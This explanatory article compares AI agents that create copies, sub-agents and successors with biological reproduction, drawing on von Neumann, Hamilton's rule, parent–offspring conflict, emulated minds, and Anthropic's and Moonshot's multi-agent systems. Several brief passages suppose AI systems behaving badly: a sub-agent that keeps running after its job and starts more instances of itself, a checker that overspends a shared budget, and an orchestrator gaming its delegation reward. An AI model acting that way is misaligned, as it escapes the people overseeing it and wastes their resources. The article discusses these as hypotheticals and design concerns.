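# AI systems that create other AI systems for specialised roles, and how this differs from biological reproduction

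## What it means for an AI system to reproduce

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that runs in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool to carry it out, and reading the result before choosing again. Agents now use that loop to make other agents. An agent with a long task may start helpers and give each one part of the work. Coding agents rewrite the software that will run later versions of themselves, and they do some of the work of training new models. People tend to describe this with words from biology, such as parent, offspring and lineage (a chain of systems in which each was made from or by the one before). These words fit some cases much better than others, and it helps to start with what an agent can pass on.

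### The parts of an agent

A university might run a research agent that writes reviews of the medical literature. The agent's core is its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds to any text. They sit in a large file on a server and have no effect unless a program repeatedly feeds them text and acts on the output. Engineers call everything they put around the model the scaffold. It includes this program, the instructions ("cite only papers you have opened"), the memory (a folder of notes from earlier reviews), and tools such as a search engine and a PDF reader. The agent also holds credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to outside services, such as a journal database that the university pays for.

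Each of these parts can change independently of the others. The university can swap in the weights of a newer model and keep the old instructions and notes. An engineer can change one line of the instructions in seconds without touching the weights. A new agent can start with the whole notes folder, three files from it, or none, and whoever sets it up can leave the search engine off its list of tools. Credentials are the most unusual part, because an agent can lose access without any change to its files. If the university cancels the database key, every agent that holds the key loses access at once.

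An agent that starts another agent rarely handles the weights itself. It sends a request to a server that already stores the weights file, and thousands of agents can use the same file. So for an AI agent, someone specifies each part of the inheritance separately, where inheritance means whatever a created system receives from its parent.

### Copy, sub-agent, successor

Suppose requests pile up and the research agent starts a second instance of itself, with the same weights, instructions, notes and tools. The second instance is a copy, but the two match only at the start. An hour later, one has read about migraine and the other about malaria, so their notes differ.

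Suppose a review draws on forty papers and somebody has to check every figure against the original tables. The research agent creates a sub-agent for that one job and becomes its parent agent. It writes the sub-agent a new instruction, gives it the PDF reader but not the database key, perhaps picks a smaller and cheaper model for it, and starts it. The sub-agent returns a list of errors and stops.

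Over the summer, the university lets the agent revise itself. The agent goes through its failed reviews, rewrites its search procedure and drafts better instructions, and the new version takes over in the autumn. Alternatively, the agent collects examples from its best reviews, and engineers use them to train new weights. In both cases the result is a successor, a lasting system that an earlier one built wholly or partly and that takes over or extends the earlier one's work.

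| In the research example | Copy | Sub-agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the same | the same, or another model's | the same, or newly trained |
| Instructions | the same | new, for one job | revised |
| Memory | all of it, at the start | what the job needs | kept, often reorganised |
| Credentials | the same, if the university allows it | few or none | whatever the university grants |
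| Lifespan | as long as someone runs it | until the job ends | until something replaces it |

These categories overlap in practice. If the research agent splits the forty papers between itself and an identical instance, that instance is both a copy and a sub-agent. If the agent saves the figure-checking instruction and reuses it in every later review, the instruction outlasts the temporary helper it was written for.

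### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Whether any of these acts counts as reproduction depends on how strictly the word is defined, and the mathematician John von Neumann set a strict standard. In *The general and logical theory of automata* (1948), he imagined a reservoir full of loose elementary parts, of about a dozen kinds, and asked whether a machine floating in it could assemble another machine exactly like itself. There is reason to doubt it, because a factory is usually more complicated than its products, which suggests that in a chain of machines building machines, each would be simpler than the one before.

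His model was Alan Turing's universal automaton, a computing machine that can imitate any other computing machine once it has a description of it. Turing's machines only write on tape. Von Neumann wanted machines whose output is machines, and he put one together from three units:

1. The constructor, A. Give A a description I(X) of any machine X, and A builds X out of the parts around it.
2. The copier, B. Give B any description, and B makes a second one identical to it. Von Neumann compared it to a device that reads a punched tape and punches another.
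3. The controller, C. With I(X) in place, C first has A build X. Then it has B copy I(X), puts the copy into the new X, and cuts X loose.

Call the three units together D. What D does with a description is then:

D + I(X) → X + I(X)

The parent, still intact, is left off the right-hand side. X can be any machine at all, so let it be D:

D + I(D) → D + I(D)

What comes out is what went in, description included, and the offspring can do the same again.

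The machine doesn't need a description that contains itself, because I(D) describes D without its insert. A, B and C work on any description, so a designer can finish D before writing I(D), and inserting I(D) afterwards changes nothing in D.

If the description also had to cover the insert, it would contain a description of itself, which would contain another, without end. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) describes the same problem in a factory, where the instructions for copying the instructions would also need copying. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description, I(D), in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. In the lecture notes *Evolutionary Systems and Biologically-inspired computing*, Rocha (2025) calls these the active and passive roles of the description.

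According to *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012), DNA has the same double role, since cells both copy it as a physical structure and read it as instructions. Von Neumann worked out this logic five years before Watson and Crick published the double helix. But he thought the comparison was limited, because a natural gene probably holds only general cues rather than a complete description of what it helps to build. An AI agent's files are closer to his machine than to a gene in this respect, because they specify the weights and scaffold exactly.

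The scheme also works at a very small scale. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) proves that a network of simple artificial neurons can reproduce itself exactly with a program of 27 instructions. The program uses twenty instructions to decode a recipe into the thing it describes, rewinds the tape, and then uses six more to copy the recipe without decoding it. Every later generation is identical to the first. However, the network outputs a string of symbols, which a separate operation has to turn back into a running network.

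That separate operation matters for AI agents because it raises the question of how much a thing must do for itself to count as reproducing. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) applies a strict standard to von Neumann's units. A constructor with its own description builds another constructor but does not copy the description, so the offspring is sterile until someone supplies a new description. A copier can duplicate the description, but the description then does none of the copying itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to computers. Duplicating a file is easy and common, but it is not self-reproduction because the file depends on other things to do it. By that standard, the research agent that starts a copy has done very little reproducing, since it only sends a request and the data centre does the constructing and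 copying.

The strict standard would also exclude genes and von Neumann's machine, however. *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery, and von Neumann's machine needs a reservoir that someone has stocked with finished parts. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls things that multiply by means of outside machinery "scaffolded reproducers" (engineers use the word "scaffolded" differently). Viruses are a standard example, and *The concept of scaffolded agent seems interesting to explore*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explores applying the idea to agents built from language models. Independence comes in degrees, so it is more informative to ask which of the four pieces (constructor, copier, controller, description) a particular agent controls and which belong to someone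 else.

A can also build machines other than D if given their descriptions. These machines may be larger than A itself, because the description specifies the extra size and complexity. Von Neumann concluded that machines above some minimum level of complication can build machines as complicated as themselves, or more so, while those below it can build only simpler ones.

He also considered replacing I(D) with I(D+F), where F is any other machine. The result reproduces itself and makes F as a by-product. He likened this to a gene that copies itself and also causes an enzyme to be produced. If a random error occurs in the part of the description that covers F, the line continues but makes a slightly different by-product, F′. An error in the part that covers D usually ends the line.

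A sub-agent is typically an F. The parent specifies, builds and uses it, but it has no part in making the next parent, much as an ant colony raises workers that do not breed. A successor is a revised D, so mistakes in building it can also pass to the systems it goes on to build.

### The conditions for natural selection

Reproduction alone does not produce evolution. If the university ran a thousand identical research agents and replaced each with an identical copy, the agents would never change. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, wrote that evolution also requires individuals to vary, the variants to survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring to be correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. He pointed out that these principles don't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance and apply to any entities that meet them. They don't require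 scarcity either. For example, two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth will undergo selection if one divides faster.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, made a small correction to the third condition. The trait has to be heritable, but reproductive success does not. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height runs in families. The population gets taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success in the next generation. With this correction, the conditions are variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when inherited differences affect how many descendants each variant leaves.

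Individuals can differ in how fast they reproduce. Godfrey-Smith describes a case in which every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day to split and type B takes two. Type A then multiplies by 2 each day and type B by √2 (about 1.41), so type A comes to make up nearly all of the population even though every individual produces the same number of offspring.

Heredity can involve only a faint resemblance between parents and offspring. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parents of size 0.75 have three offspring each, with an average size of 0.85, and parents of size 1 have four, with an average size of 0.9. If the two kinds of parent start in equal numbers, the population's average size still rises in one generation, from 0.875 to about 0.879.

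Godfrey-Smith's theory does not require variation to be random. Selection can act on changes that someone intended as improvements, though it then explains less of the outcome. The theory also draws no important line between natural and artificial selection, so it still applies when people choose which variants to reproduce. Two versions of the research agent might have different instructions. If departments prefer one and start it more often, and each new instance receives the instructions of the version it came from, all three conditions hold. If the university only shuts down the worse version and starts nothing new, that is culling, which Godfrey-Smith counts as only part of the process. Some later writers, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would accept differences in persistence alone as sufficient.

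### Germ cells and body cells

In many animals, only the germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, contribute to the next generation. The other cells, called body cells or soma, die with the individual. In the late nineteenth century, the biologist August Weismann argued that hereditary information passes from the germline to the body and never back, as *Closing the circle of germline and stem cells* explains, so changes in body cells are not inherited. On this view, Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of traits acquired during life, cannot happen. A blacksmith's children, for example, do not inherit the muscles he built at the forge. This barrier between body and germline is not complete. Bline, Le Goff and Allard (2020), in *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?*, describe work in rodents where diet and stress alter small RNA fragments in sperm. When researchers injected such fragments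 from male mice on a high-fat diet into fertilised eggs, the offspring developed metabolic problems. Bline and colleagues would abandon the idea of a barrier altogether. An AI agent has no such barrier unless someone builds one. The research agent's notes are stored in a file, and its successor can receive the whole file the same day.

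## How creating an agent for a role differs from having offspring

Creating an agent differs from having offspring in several ways, one of which is the lack of a barrier between body and germline. The table compares a pair of foxes raising a cub with the university's research agent starting a sub-agent to check the figures in forty papers.

| | Foxes raise a cub | The research agent starts a figure-checker |
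|---|---|---|
| Why a new individual appears | the foxes mated; the cub has no job to fill | forty papers need checking |
| Who chooses the design | nobody, beyond the choice of a mate | the parent agent, within the university's limits |
| How exact the copy is | a random half of each parent's genes, with some new mutations | identical weights if it runs on the same model, but deliberately different instructions |
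| Whether acquired traits pass on | hardly at all through the genes | yes, as any note the parent puts in its files |
| How many sources it combines | two parents | as many as the parent can draw on |
| What it costs | weeks of pregnancy and months of feeding | computing time while the job runs |
| When it ends | at death, whatever the fox is doing | when it returns its list of errors |

People sometimes have children for a reason. A farming couple may hope for help with the harvest, but their hope doesn't affect which genes the child inherits. The child also needs years of care before it can help, and may prefer other work. When the research agent needs its figures checked, it designs a sub-agent for that task. It writes the instruction "compare every figure in the review with the table it came from", and the sub-agent starts comparing within seconds.

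Animal breeding resembles creating an agent for a role more closely than ordinary reproduction does. A shepherd who wants a calmer dog can mate calm parents, but has to work with whichever puppies are born, over many generations. An agent can write the trait it wants into a sub-agent's instructions, although a sub-agent told "never guess" can still guess.

Even exact copies of an agent can behave differently. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two figure-checkers that start from identical files may return different lists.

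Animals acquire useful traits during life, such as immune defences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the genes behind certain immune cells mutate at a very high rate until one cell recognises an invader and multiplies. The body accumulates successful cells over the years and loses them all at death. Mothers of some species pass on part of this defence, but it soon disappears as the young build their own. AI developers, by contrast, can keep what a system has acquired. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) compares the retraining of AI models to Lamarckian inheritance, because changes that improve performance go into later versions.

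A sub-agent can also pass acquired traits back to its parent. Suppose the figure-checker discovers that one journal prints standard errors where the others print standard deviations. It can report this to its parent, which can tell the next ten checkers. A fox cub that learns to open a latch cannot add that skill to its mother's genes.

An agent's ancestry is hard to trace when it draws on many sources. The figure-checker might run on one company's weights, follow instructions from a colleague's library and start with notes from three earlier reviews. One agent started it and is its parent in that sense, but it has no single line of descent. Bacteria also pick up genes from neighbours, though most of what a bacterium inherits comes from the cell that divided.

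Offspring and agents also differ in what limits their number. A vixen feeds every cub, so her own strength limits how many she can raise. Most of the expense of an AI model is in training the weights, before any copies exist. Each further instance costs only its running time, and the university pays for that, not the research agent. Nothing in the agent's own condition stops it from starting a thousand checkers, so any limit has to come from its instructions or from a budget that someone else sets.

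### Sterile workers and body cells

A sub-agent is more like a worker honeybee or a body cell than a fox cub. A worker honeybee nurses larvae, builds comb and forages, and normally leaves no offspring. The same genes can produce a worker or a queen, depending largely on what the colony feeds the larva. Similarly, a liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genome but differ in which genes are active. One set of weights can likewise become a figure-checker or a translator, depending on its instructions.

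The roles have different origins, however. The worker bee's role evolved by natural selection over millions of years. Colonies with better workers raised more queens and males, and only these breeding members passed on the genes that produce workers. The research agent can design its figure-checker in an afternoon and may never use the design again. Agents are much more flexible because they can create roles that have never been tried, but a badly designed sub-agent may get its first test on the real job.

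Body cells occasionally escape their role. Rainey's clearest example is transmissible cancer, in which a tumour cell from one animal survives in another and keeps spreading. Such cancers exist in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish. They descend from ordinary body cells that evaded the host's controls, and they now evolve as populations of their own. The AI counterpart would be a figure-checker that kept running after its job ended and started more instances of itself. Its temporary role would not prevent this, so a person or program has to make sure it stops.

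### Hamilton's rule

Sterile workers were a puzzle for Darwin. If natural selection favours traits that increase an animal's offspring, it is hard to see how it could produce an animal that has none. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. His rule is that selection favours helping when

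rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and r is their relatedness. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) describes r as a discount for substituting the recipient's reproduction for the helper's own.

*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* derives the rule by following one copy of a gene for helping. The helper certainly carries this copy, so its loss of c offspring counts in full. The recipient carries a copy from the same recent ancestor with probability r, so its gain of b offspring counts as rb on average. The gene becomes more common if rb is greater than c.

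For full siblings, r is 1/2, because your mother had two copies of each gene and your sister had an even chance of getting the same one you did. The same is true of your father's genes. Natural selection therefore favours helping a full sibling only when b is more than twice c. If a bird gives up two chicks of her own to help her sister, for example, the sister has to raise more than four extra chicks as a result.

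For clones, r is 1, so the condition becomes b > c and any net gain is enough. This explains why a liver cell gives up all its own descendants to help keep alive the egg and sperm cells, which carry the same genes. Mutations, including those that start cancers, can upset this arrangement because a mutant cell no longer shares the altered gene with the rest of the body.

Honeybees fall between these cases. Males have only one set of chromosomes, so all of a male's sperm are identical. Two workers with the same father share everything on his side and half of what comes from their mother, which gives (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. (Honeybee queens mate with several males, so many workers in a hive are only half-sisters.)

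The geneticist Brian Charlesworth pointed out that a gene for self-sacrifice can disappear even when the rule favours the sacrifice. If a young bird gives up its own reproduction to save four younger siblings, rb is 4 × 1/2 = 2 and c is 1, so the rule favours the sacrifice. But if every bird with the gene does this, none of them breeds and the gene disappears. The gene can survive only if it acts in just some of its carriers. Bees meet this condition because queens carry the genes for being a worker without becoming workers.

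### Whether copies of a model are related

Hamilton's rule does not apply well to two sub-agents with different instructions, even if they run on the same weights. Treating them as clones would set r to 1, which implies that each should help the other whenever the total gain is positive.

Relatedness (r) in Hamilton's sense depends on the rest of the population. It measures how much more likely two relatives are than two random members of the population to share the genes that differ between individuals, since selection can act only on those genes. This is the usual reply to the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who objected that humans share more than 99% of their genes, so r between strangers should be nearly 1 and people should be as generous to a stranger as to a twin. If a university runs all its agents on one model, the weights are like the 99% because they are the same in every agent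 and give no agent a reason to favour any other. The instructions do vary, and measured by those, two agents with identical weights may be unrelated.

The costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule are also missing, because Hamilton counted them in offspring and a sub-agent that stops after one job has none. The rule would start to apply if some versions of an agent multiplied faster than others, as in simulations where agents reproduce. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) used neuroevolution, which evolves neural networks by mutation and selection, on a population of simulated agents that bred and evolved continuously. The agents could tell adults, infants and their own offspring apart, and the experimenters built in nothing else about kinship. The agents still evolved to feed their kin at a cost to themselves, because genes for feeding one's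 own young could spread.

A model could still favour its copies for some other reason, for instance because it learned in training to treat them as allies. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how language models behave when they believe they are facing themselves. They used a public goods game with two players and twenty rounds. Each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6 and the players split it equally, so a player who put in C points, out of a total of T, ended the round with:

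(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

For each point a player contributes, it gets back 0.8, a net loss of 0.2, and its partner gains 0.8. In Hamilton's terms, c is 0.2 and b is 0.8, so his rule favours contributing whenever r is above 1/4. A player that treated its partner as a sibling or a clone would contribute all 10 points every time.

Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or that it was playing a model with its own name. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o was really playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed less to a supposed copy of themselves, by 2.3 points on average for GPT-4o and 2.8 for Qwen3. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, they contributed more to the supposed copy, by about 3 points for GPT-4o and 3.3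 for Sonnet 4. (One sentence in the paper reports a fall here too, but its table shows the rise.)

Some of this came from the wording. In the first version, each round repeated the rules and the opponent's name, and Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on these reminders, which may have made it suspicious. When Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons, the differences in the same pairings fell below 0.7 points, and some reversed. These are older models in a toy game, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. But the experiment does not support the idea that a model will reliably cooperate with its copies because they are copies, since whether a familiar name helped or hurt depended on the instructions.

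Roboticists who borrow Hamilton's rule have dropped genetic relatedness altogether. In Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, cost and benefit are changes in how quickly agents reach their goals, and the relatedness of agent i to agent j is the importance of j's task divided by the importance of i's:

r = wⱼ / wᵢ

If j's task matters four times as much as i's, r is 4, and i should accept a loss of up to four times j's gain. For j, r is 1/4. Genetic relatedness, by contrast, can't exceed 1, and between full siblings it is the same in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, two agents have to swap places and block each other's way. When their tasks matter equally, each gives way a little. When the blue agent's task matters less than the red one's, the blue agent backs away from its own goal until they can pass, then takes the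 longer detour.

*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) defines relatedness even more loosely, as any alignment or interdependence between robots. This is good engineering, but it makes r a priority that a designer sets. Two agents can therefore have any value of r, whether they have the same weights or nothing in common.

### Parent–offspring conflict

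In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers showed that a parent and its offspring should often disagree about how much help the offspring gets, even when both behave as selection favours. A mother is equally related to all her young, so selection favours mothers who divide their care to raise as many as possible. Each of the young is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so selection favours offspring that take more than an even share.

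Suppose an extra week of milk would raise one cub's expected number of offspring by 1 and lower the total for its future full siblings by 1.5. The mother should wean the cub, because the loss is larger than the gain. For the cub, its siblings' loss counts at half value, 0.75, so it should keep begging. In general, mother and cub disagree when the siblings' loss is between one and two times the cub's gain. Above that, the cub also does better by stopping.

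A shared computing budget can cause a similar conflict. Suppose the figure-checker could improve the review by 1 unit by rereading every table a third time, while a translator could use the same money to improve it by 1.5. The review would be better if the checker stopped, but if its instructions mention only finding errors, it gives the translator's work no weight and will carry on long after a fox cub would have stopped begging. The research agent can remove the conflict by telling the checker about the rest of the job and its share of the budget, whereas a vixen can't change how much her cubs value each other.

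This conflict comes from a narrow instruction, so it isn't yet the kind Trivers described, which requires offspring whose greed is heritable and leads to more descendants. The university could accidentally create that kind if it kept the instructions under which checkers reported the most errors and reused them in later reviews. Instructions that led checkers to take more of the budget would then tend to be kept, even if the reviews as a whole got worse. The parent agent and its sub-agents would be under different selection pressures, as a vixen and her cubs are.

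### Offspring or product

A beaver also builds its dam for a purpose, and the dam can outlast the beaver and affect its descendants, but nobody calls it the beaver's offspring. Rainey's account helps explain why. Dams and tools usually stay part of the environment, outside the process by which parents produce offspring. Something a lineage makes can become part of an evolving individual only if the lineage reliably passes it from parent to offspring, so that the combination varies, reproduces and inherits as a unit.

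Rainey was writing about people and AI, not about agents and their sub-agents. His main example is a society in which every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. The rule of transmission matters more to him than the device, because it could allow families and their AI systems to evolve together. Without it, the AI is a tool that each generation picks up again. Rainey warns that if the two did evolve together, nothing guarantees that the humans would stay in charge. For comparison, free-living bacteria lost most of their genes as they became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy.

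By the same test, the figure-checker is a product, since the next research agent would be the same if the checker had never run. That changes if each research agent improves the checking instructions after every review and passes them to its successor, because the instructions are then part of what successors inherit.

Biologists have argued over similar cases, such as animal burrows that later generations reuse. Richard Dawkins treats such a burrow as an effect of the digger's genes. Kim Sterelny and colleagues count it as something that can itself be inherited, because its features pass from one generation to the next without going through DNA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any case described in one way can be redescribed in the other, so the choice is partly a matter of convenience.

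The philosopher James Griesemer sets a stricter test. He argues that reproduction requires material overlap, meaning that parts of the parent become parts of the offspring. A dividing cell passes this test. An agent that asks a server to start another instance fails it, at least on a literal reading, because nothing physical passes from one to the other. Godfrey-Smith objects that viruses don't always pass on material either, and Griesemer has replied that his main concern was that parents cause their offspring. A sub-agent meets that weaker condition, but so does a dam, which is not its builder's offspring. Rainey's test is more useful here because it separates a checker that leaves nothing behind from a design that every successor receives.

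### Emulated minds

Writers explored the consequences of easily made, temporary copies well before language models could start sub-agents. They usually imagined whole brain emulations, software models that mimic a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) calls them "ems" and assumes that companies can copy them at will. An em with a busy day ahead makes "spurs", copies that start work in the morning and end or retire by the evening. Many spur tasks take about an hour, as the spur experiences it.

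Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of a job by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends. Spurs also keep secrets well. A police spur could read someone's private files, report only whether it found a crime, and then end. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, and in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy he described most ems as copies that last a few hours.

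A figure-checker has the same working life as a spur, and ending either one takes few resources but loses its experience. They inherit very different things, however. A spur begins with a lifetime of memories, including the decision to make it, so it knows why the work matters to the person who will go on living. Hanson thinks ems would regard a spur's ending as "a part of them they choose not to remember". The figure-checker gets a paragraph of instructions and some files. If the research agent left out that the review is about children, the checker has no memories that could supply that fact.

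*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examines what would happen if groups of copies shared their aims so fully that each member was willing to stop existing for the sake of the others. Shulman called such groups superorganisms. In a seminar the same year, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared the groups to social insects.

Shulman's argument starts with productivity, because people work much better at some moments than at others. A company could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks of under an hour. The company could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest.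 Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist these practices, unlike members of a superorganism.

With copying this cheap, competing employers would keep adding workers until wages barely covered the rent on the hardware. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computing power, and emulations that insisted on their own survival could no longer afford to run. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated market. He also saw a military danger, since a society that deletes its members every day might accept losing 90% of them in a war.

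Short lives would also keep the copies loyal. Copies that run for years have different experiences, and their values may drift apart. If every copy agrees to end before then and is replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state, the group's values stay fixed. Unlike in a beehive, relatedness plays no direct part in holding these superorganisms together. Shulman says the copies' willingness to end could rest on almost any mix of beliefs, from the view that a sufficiently similar copy is a form of survival to a soldier's readiness to die for a country. Where the values are missing, the maker can add them. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually do best if B and C care equally about each other, and A can try to make them do so, which the vixen cannot do with her cubs.

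Shulman's copies, however, share values because they share the entire saved state. Two sub-agents with the same weights share much less. One may have instructions to defend a budget and the other to spend it, and Long and Teplica's results suggest that a few words of instruction can outweigh a supposed common identity. A team of sub-agents resembles Shulman's superorganism only to the extent that its designer gives the members compatible aims.

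Both thought experiments also raise the question of whether making a mind for a role is wrong. One defence is that a spur that likes its work and accepts its ending gets what it wants, and would otherwise never have existed. Parents also shape what their children want. But the company in Shulman's thought experiment keeps the copies that accept deletion and deletes the ones that object, so the survivors' consent is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them. A farmer's child, by contrast, can refuse the farm and go on living. The objection has force only if the copies have experiences or interests of their own. A 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book criticises him for tacitly assuming that ems are as human as we are while claiming to leave the philosophy of mind aside. For a figure-checker, whether it has experiences or interests needs to be settled before any question about its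 consent.

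## How an agent creates temporary specialists

Starting a sub-agent such as the figure-checker is technically simple, though deciding what to ask it for is hard. The research agent calls a tool, just as it does to search the web, and passes along some text and a few settings. A program starts the sub-agent with that text as its instructions and later returns its final message to the research agent. The research agent uses the sub-agent much as it would a search engine, but it can send longer queries and has to wait much longer for a result.

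### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose the university asks the research agent how twelve countries screen newborns for hearing loss. The agent has to decide whether to delegate, and models can judge this badly. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes the software behind the Research feature of its Claude models, reports that early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 sub-agents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers then added rules of thumb to the lead agent's instructions. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four sub-agents, and complex research might need more than ten. The question about twelve countries is therefore large enough to delegate to several sub-agents.

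Next, the parent splits the task. Splitting by country works well here because the search on Japan doesn't depend on the search on France. If one sub-agent found all the documents and another read them, the second would have to wait for the first. Anthropic's lead agent also saves its plan to memory at this stage, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and on a long job the plan might otherwise get cut off.

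The parent then writes a brief for each sub-agent. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first its lead agent wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. A better brief for the newborn review might read:

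> Find out how Japan screens newborns for hearing loss. Report the test used, the age at testing, the share of babies tested and who pays, with a source for each. Prefer health ministry documents and journal articles. Do not cover treatment. Stop after fifteen searches.

The parent also chooses a model, a set of tools, and whatever notes and permissions the job needs. Anthropic paired a stronger lead model, Claude Opus 4, with sub-agents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Directing others can be harder for a model than doing the work. In an experiment with coding agents described in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the parent wrote no briefs and only picked which earlier solution the next sub-agent should build on. The researchers used Minimax-M2.5 for the sub-agents, but it struggled as the parent, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for that role.

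The sub-agents then run in parallel. Anthropic's lead agent started three to five at a time, and each used several tools at once. Together, these two kinds of parallelism cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the lead agent had to wait for the whole set to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything. It also couldn't redirect a sub-agent halfway through, and the sub-agents couldn't coordinate with each other.

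When the reports come back, the parent merges them. This takes some judgement, because the report on Japan may give the share of hospitals that offer the test, while the others give the share of babies tested. The parent can start another sub-agent to find the missing figure. Once a sub-agent has returned its report, the program stops it, and its working notes disappear unless someone has saved them. The limit of fifteen searches keeps a sub-agent that can't find what it needs from searching indefinitely.

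### The arithmetic of twelve searches

If twelve searches take an hour each and writing up all the results takes one more hour, a single agent needs 13 hours. Twelve sub-agents can search at the same time, so the team needs two hours. Twelve times as many searchers make the work only 6.5 times faster, because the writing can't start until the searches are done. The university still pays for 13 hours of running time.

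Coordination adds to this. Suppose the parent spends five minutes writing each brief and five minutes checking each report, and does nothing else while the sub-agents run. With n sub-agents dividing the countries evenly, the total in hours is:

12/n + n/6 + 1

Twelve sub-agents now take 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 hours. Six sub-agents with two countries each take 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 hours, so adding six more saves no time. If one country needs three hours of searching, the team of twelve takes 6 hours, and eleven of its members are idle for two of those hours.

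### Fixed roles and invented roles

Nobody had planned a specialist in Japanese hearing tests before the question arrived. By contrast, engineers defined the citation agent in Anthropic's system in advance. It runs at the end of every job and matches the claims in the finished report to their sources. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct sub-agents, calls a system an "agent swarm" when the parent creates its sub-agents during the task, with their own roles, models, tools and context. In a predefined workflow, people choose the sub-agents before the task begins.

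People can test a fixed role in advance. The university could run a citation agent on a hundred old reviews, discover that it misses retracted papers, and correct its instructions. But fixed roles may not suit the question. If newborn screening in one country turns out to depend on a court ruling, a team made up of a searcher, a statistician and an editor has no agent to read it. A parent agent that can invent roles can add a legal reader when the need arises.

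However, a sub-agent labelled a legal reader has no more legal knowledge than the others if it runs on the same weights. Any advantage has to come from its instructions, its tools, and having only the judgment to read. This last advantage can be considerable, because a single agent that reads everything about twelve countries fills its context window with material irrelevant to the page it is working on.

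### Training a model to create sub-agents

Anthropic improved its lead agent mostly by rewriting the agent's instructions, whereas Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trained a model to delegate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes Agent Swarm, a feature in which a main model, the orchestrator, can create sub-agents and assign them tasks. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that the orchestrator has created roles such as "AI Researcher", "Physics Researcher" and "Fact Checker", which nobody had defined beforehand.

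Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score, called a reward, for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. This is difficult with a team because the score for the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did good work. If twelve sub-agents produce a wrong answer, eleven of them may have done good work, and a right answer doesn't prove that all twelve did. Moonshot therefore trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents ran on saved earlier versions of the model with fixed weights, and the training process treated their reports as outside information, like a web page the orchestrator had opened. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones.

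The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. With this term alone, an orchestrator that was still bad at delegating might score better by doing everything itself, and so never learn to delegate. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse". The first term, r_parallel, prevents it by rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. But the orchestrator could then earn rewards by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete.

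The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms count, and Moonshot gradually reduced both to zero. Suppose both start at 0.3, and the orchestrator scores 0.5 on a task when it works alone. If it delegates badly, the result might score only 0.4, but it also earns 0.3 for creating sub-agents and, with 80% of the subtasks finished, another 0.24. The total is 0.94, so it keeps practising delegation. By the end of training the same attempt earns only 0.4, so delegating scores higher than working alone only if it improves the result. Reducing the weights to zero also prevents the orchestrator from continuing to earn r_finish by handing out trivial subtasks.

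Moonshot also changed how it counted the orchestrator's use of time. It divided each task into stages and, for each stage t, added the main agent's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

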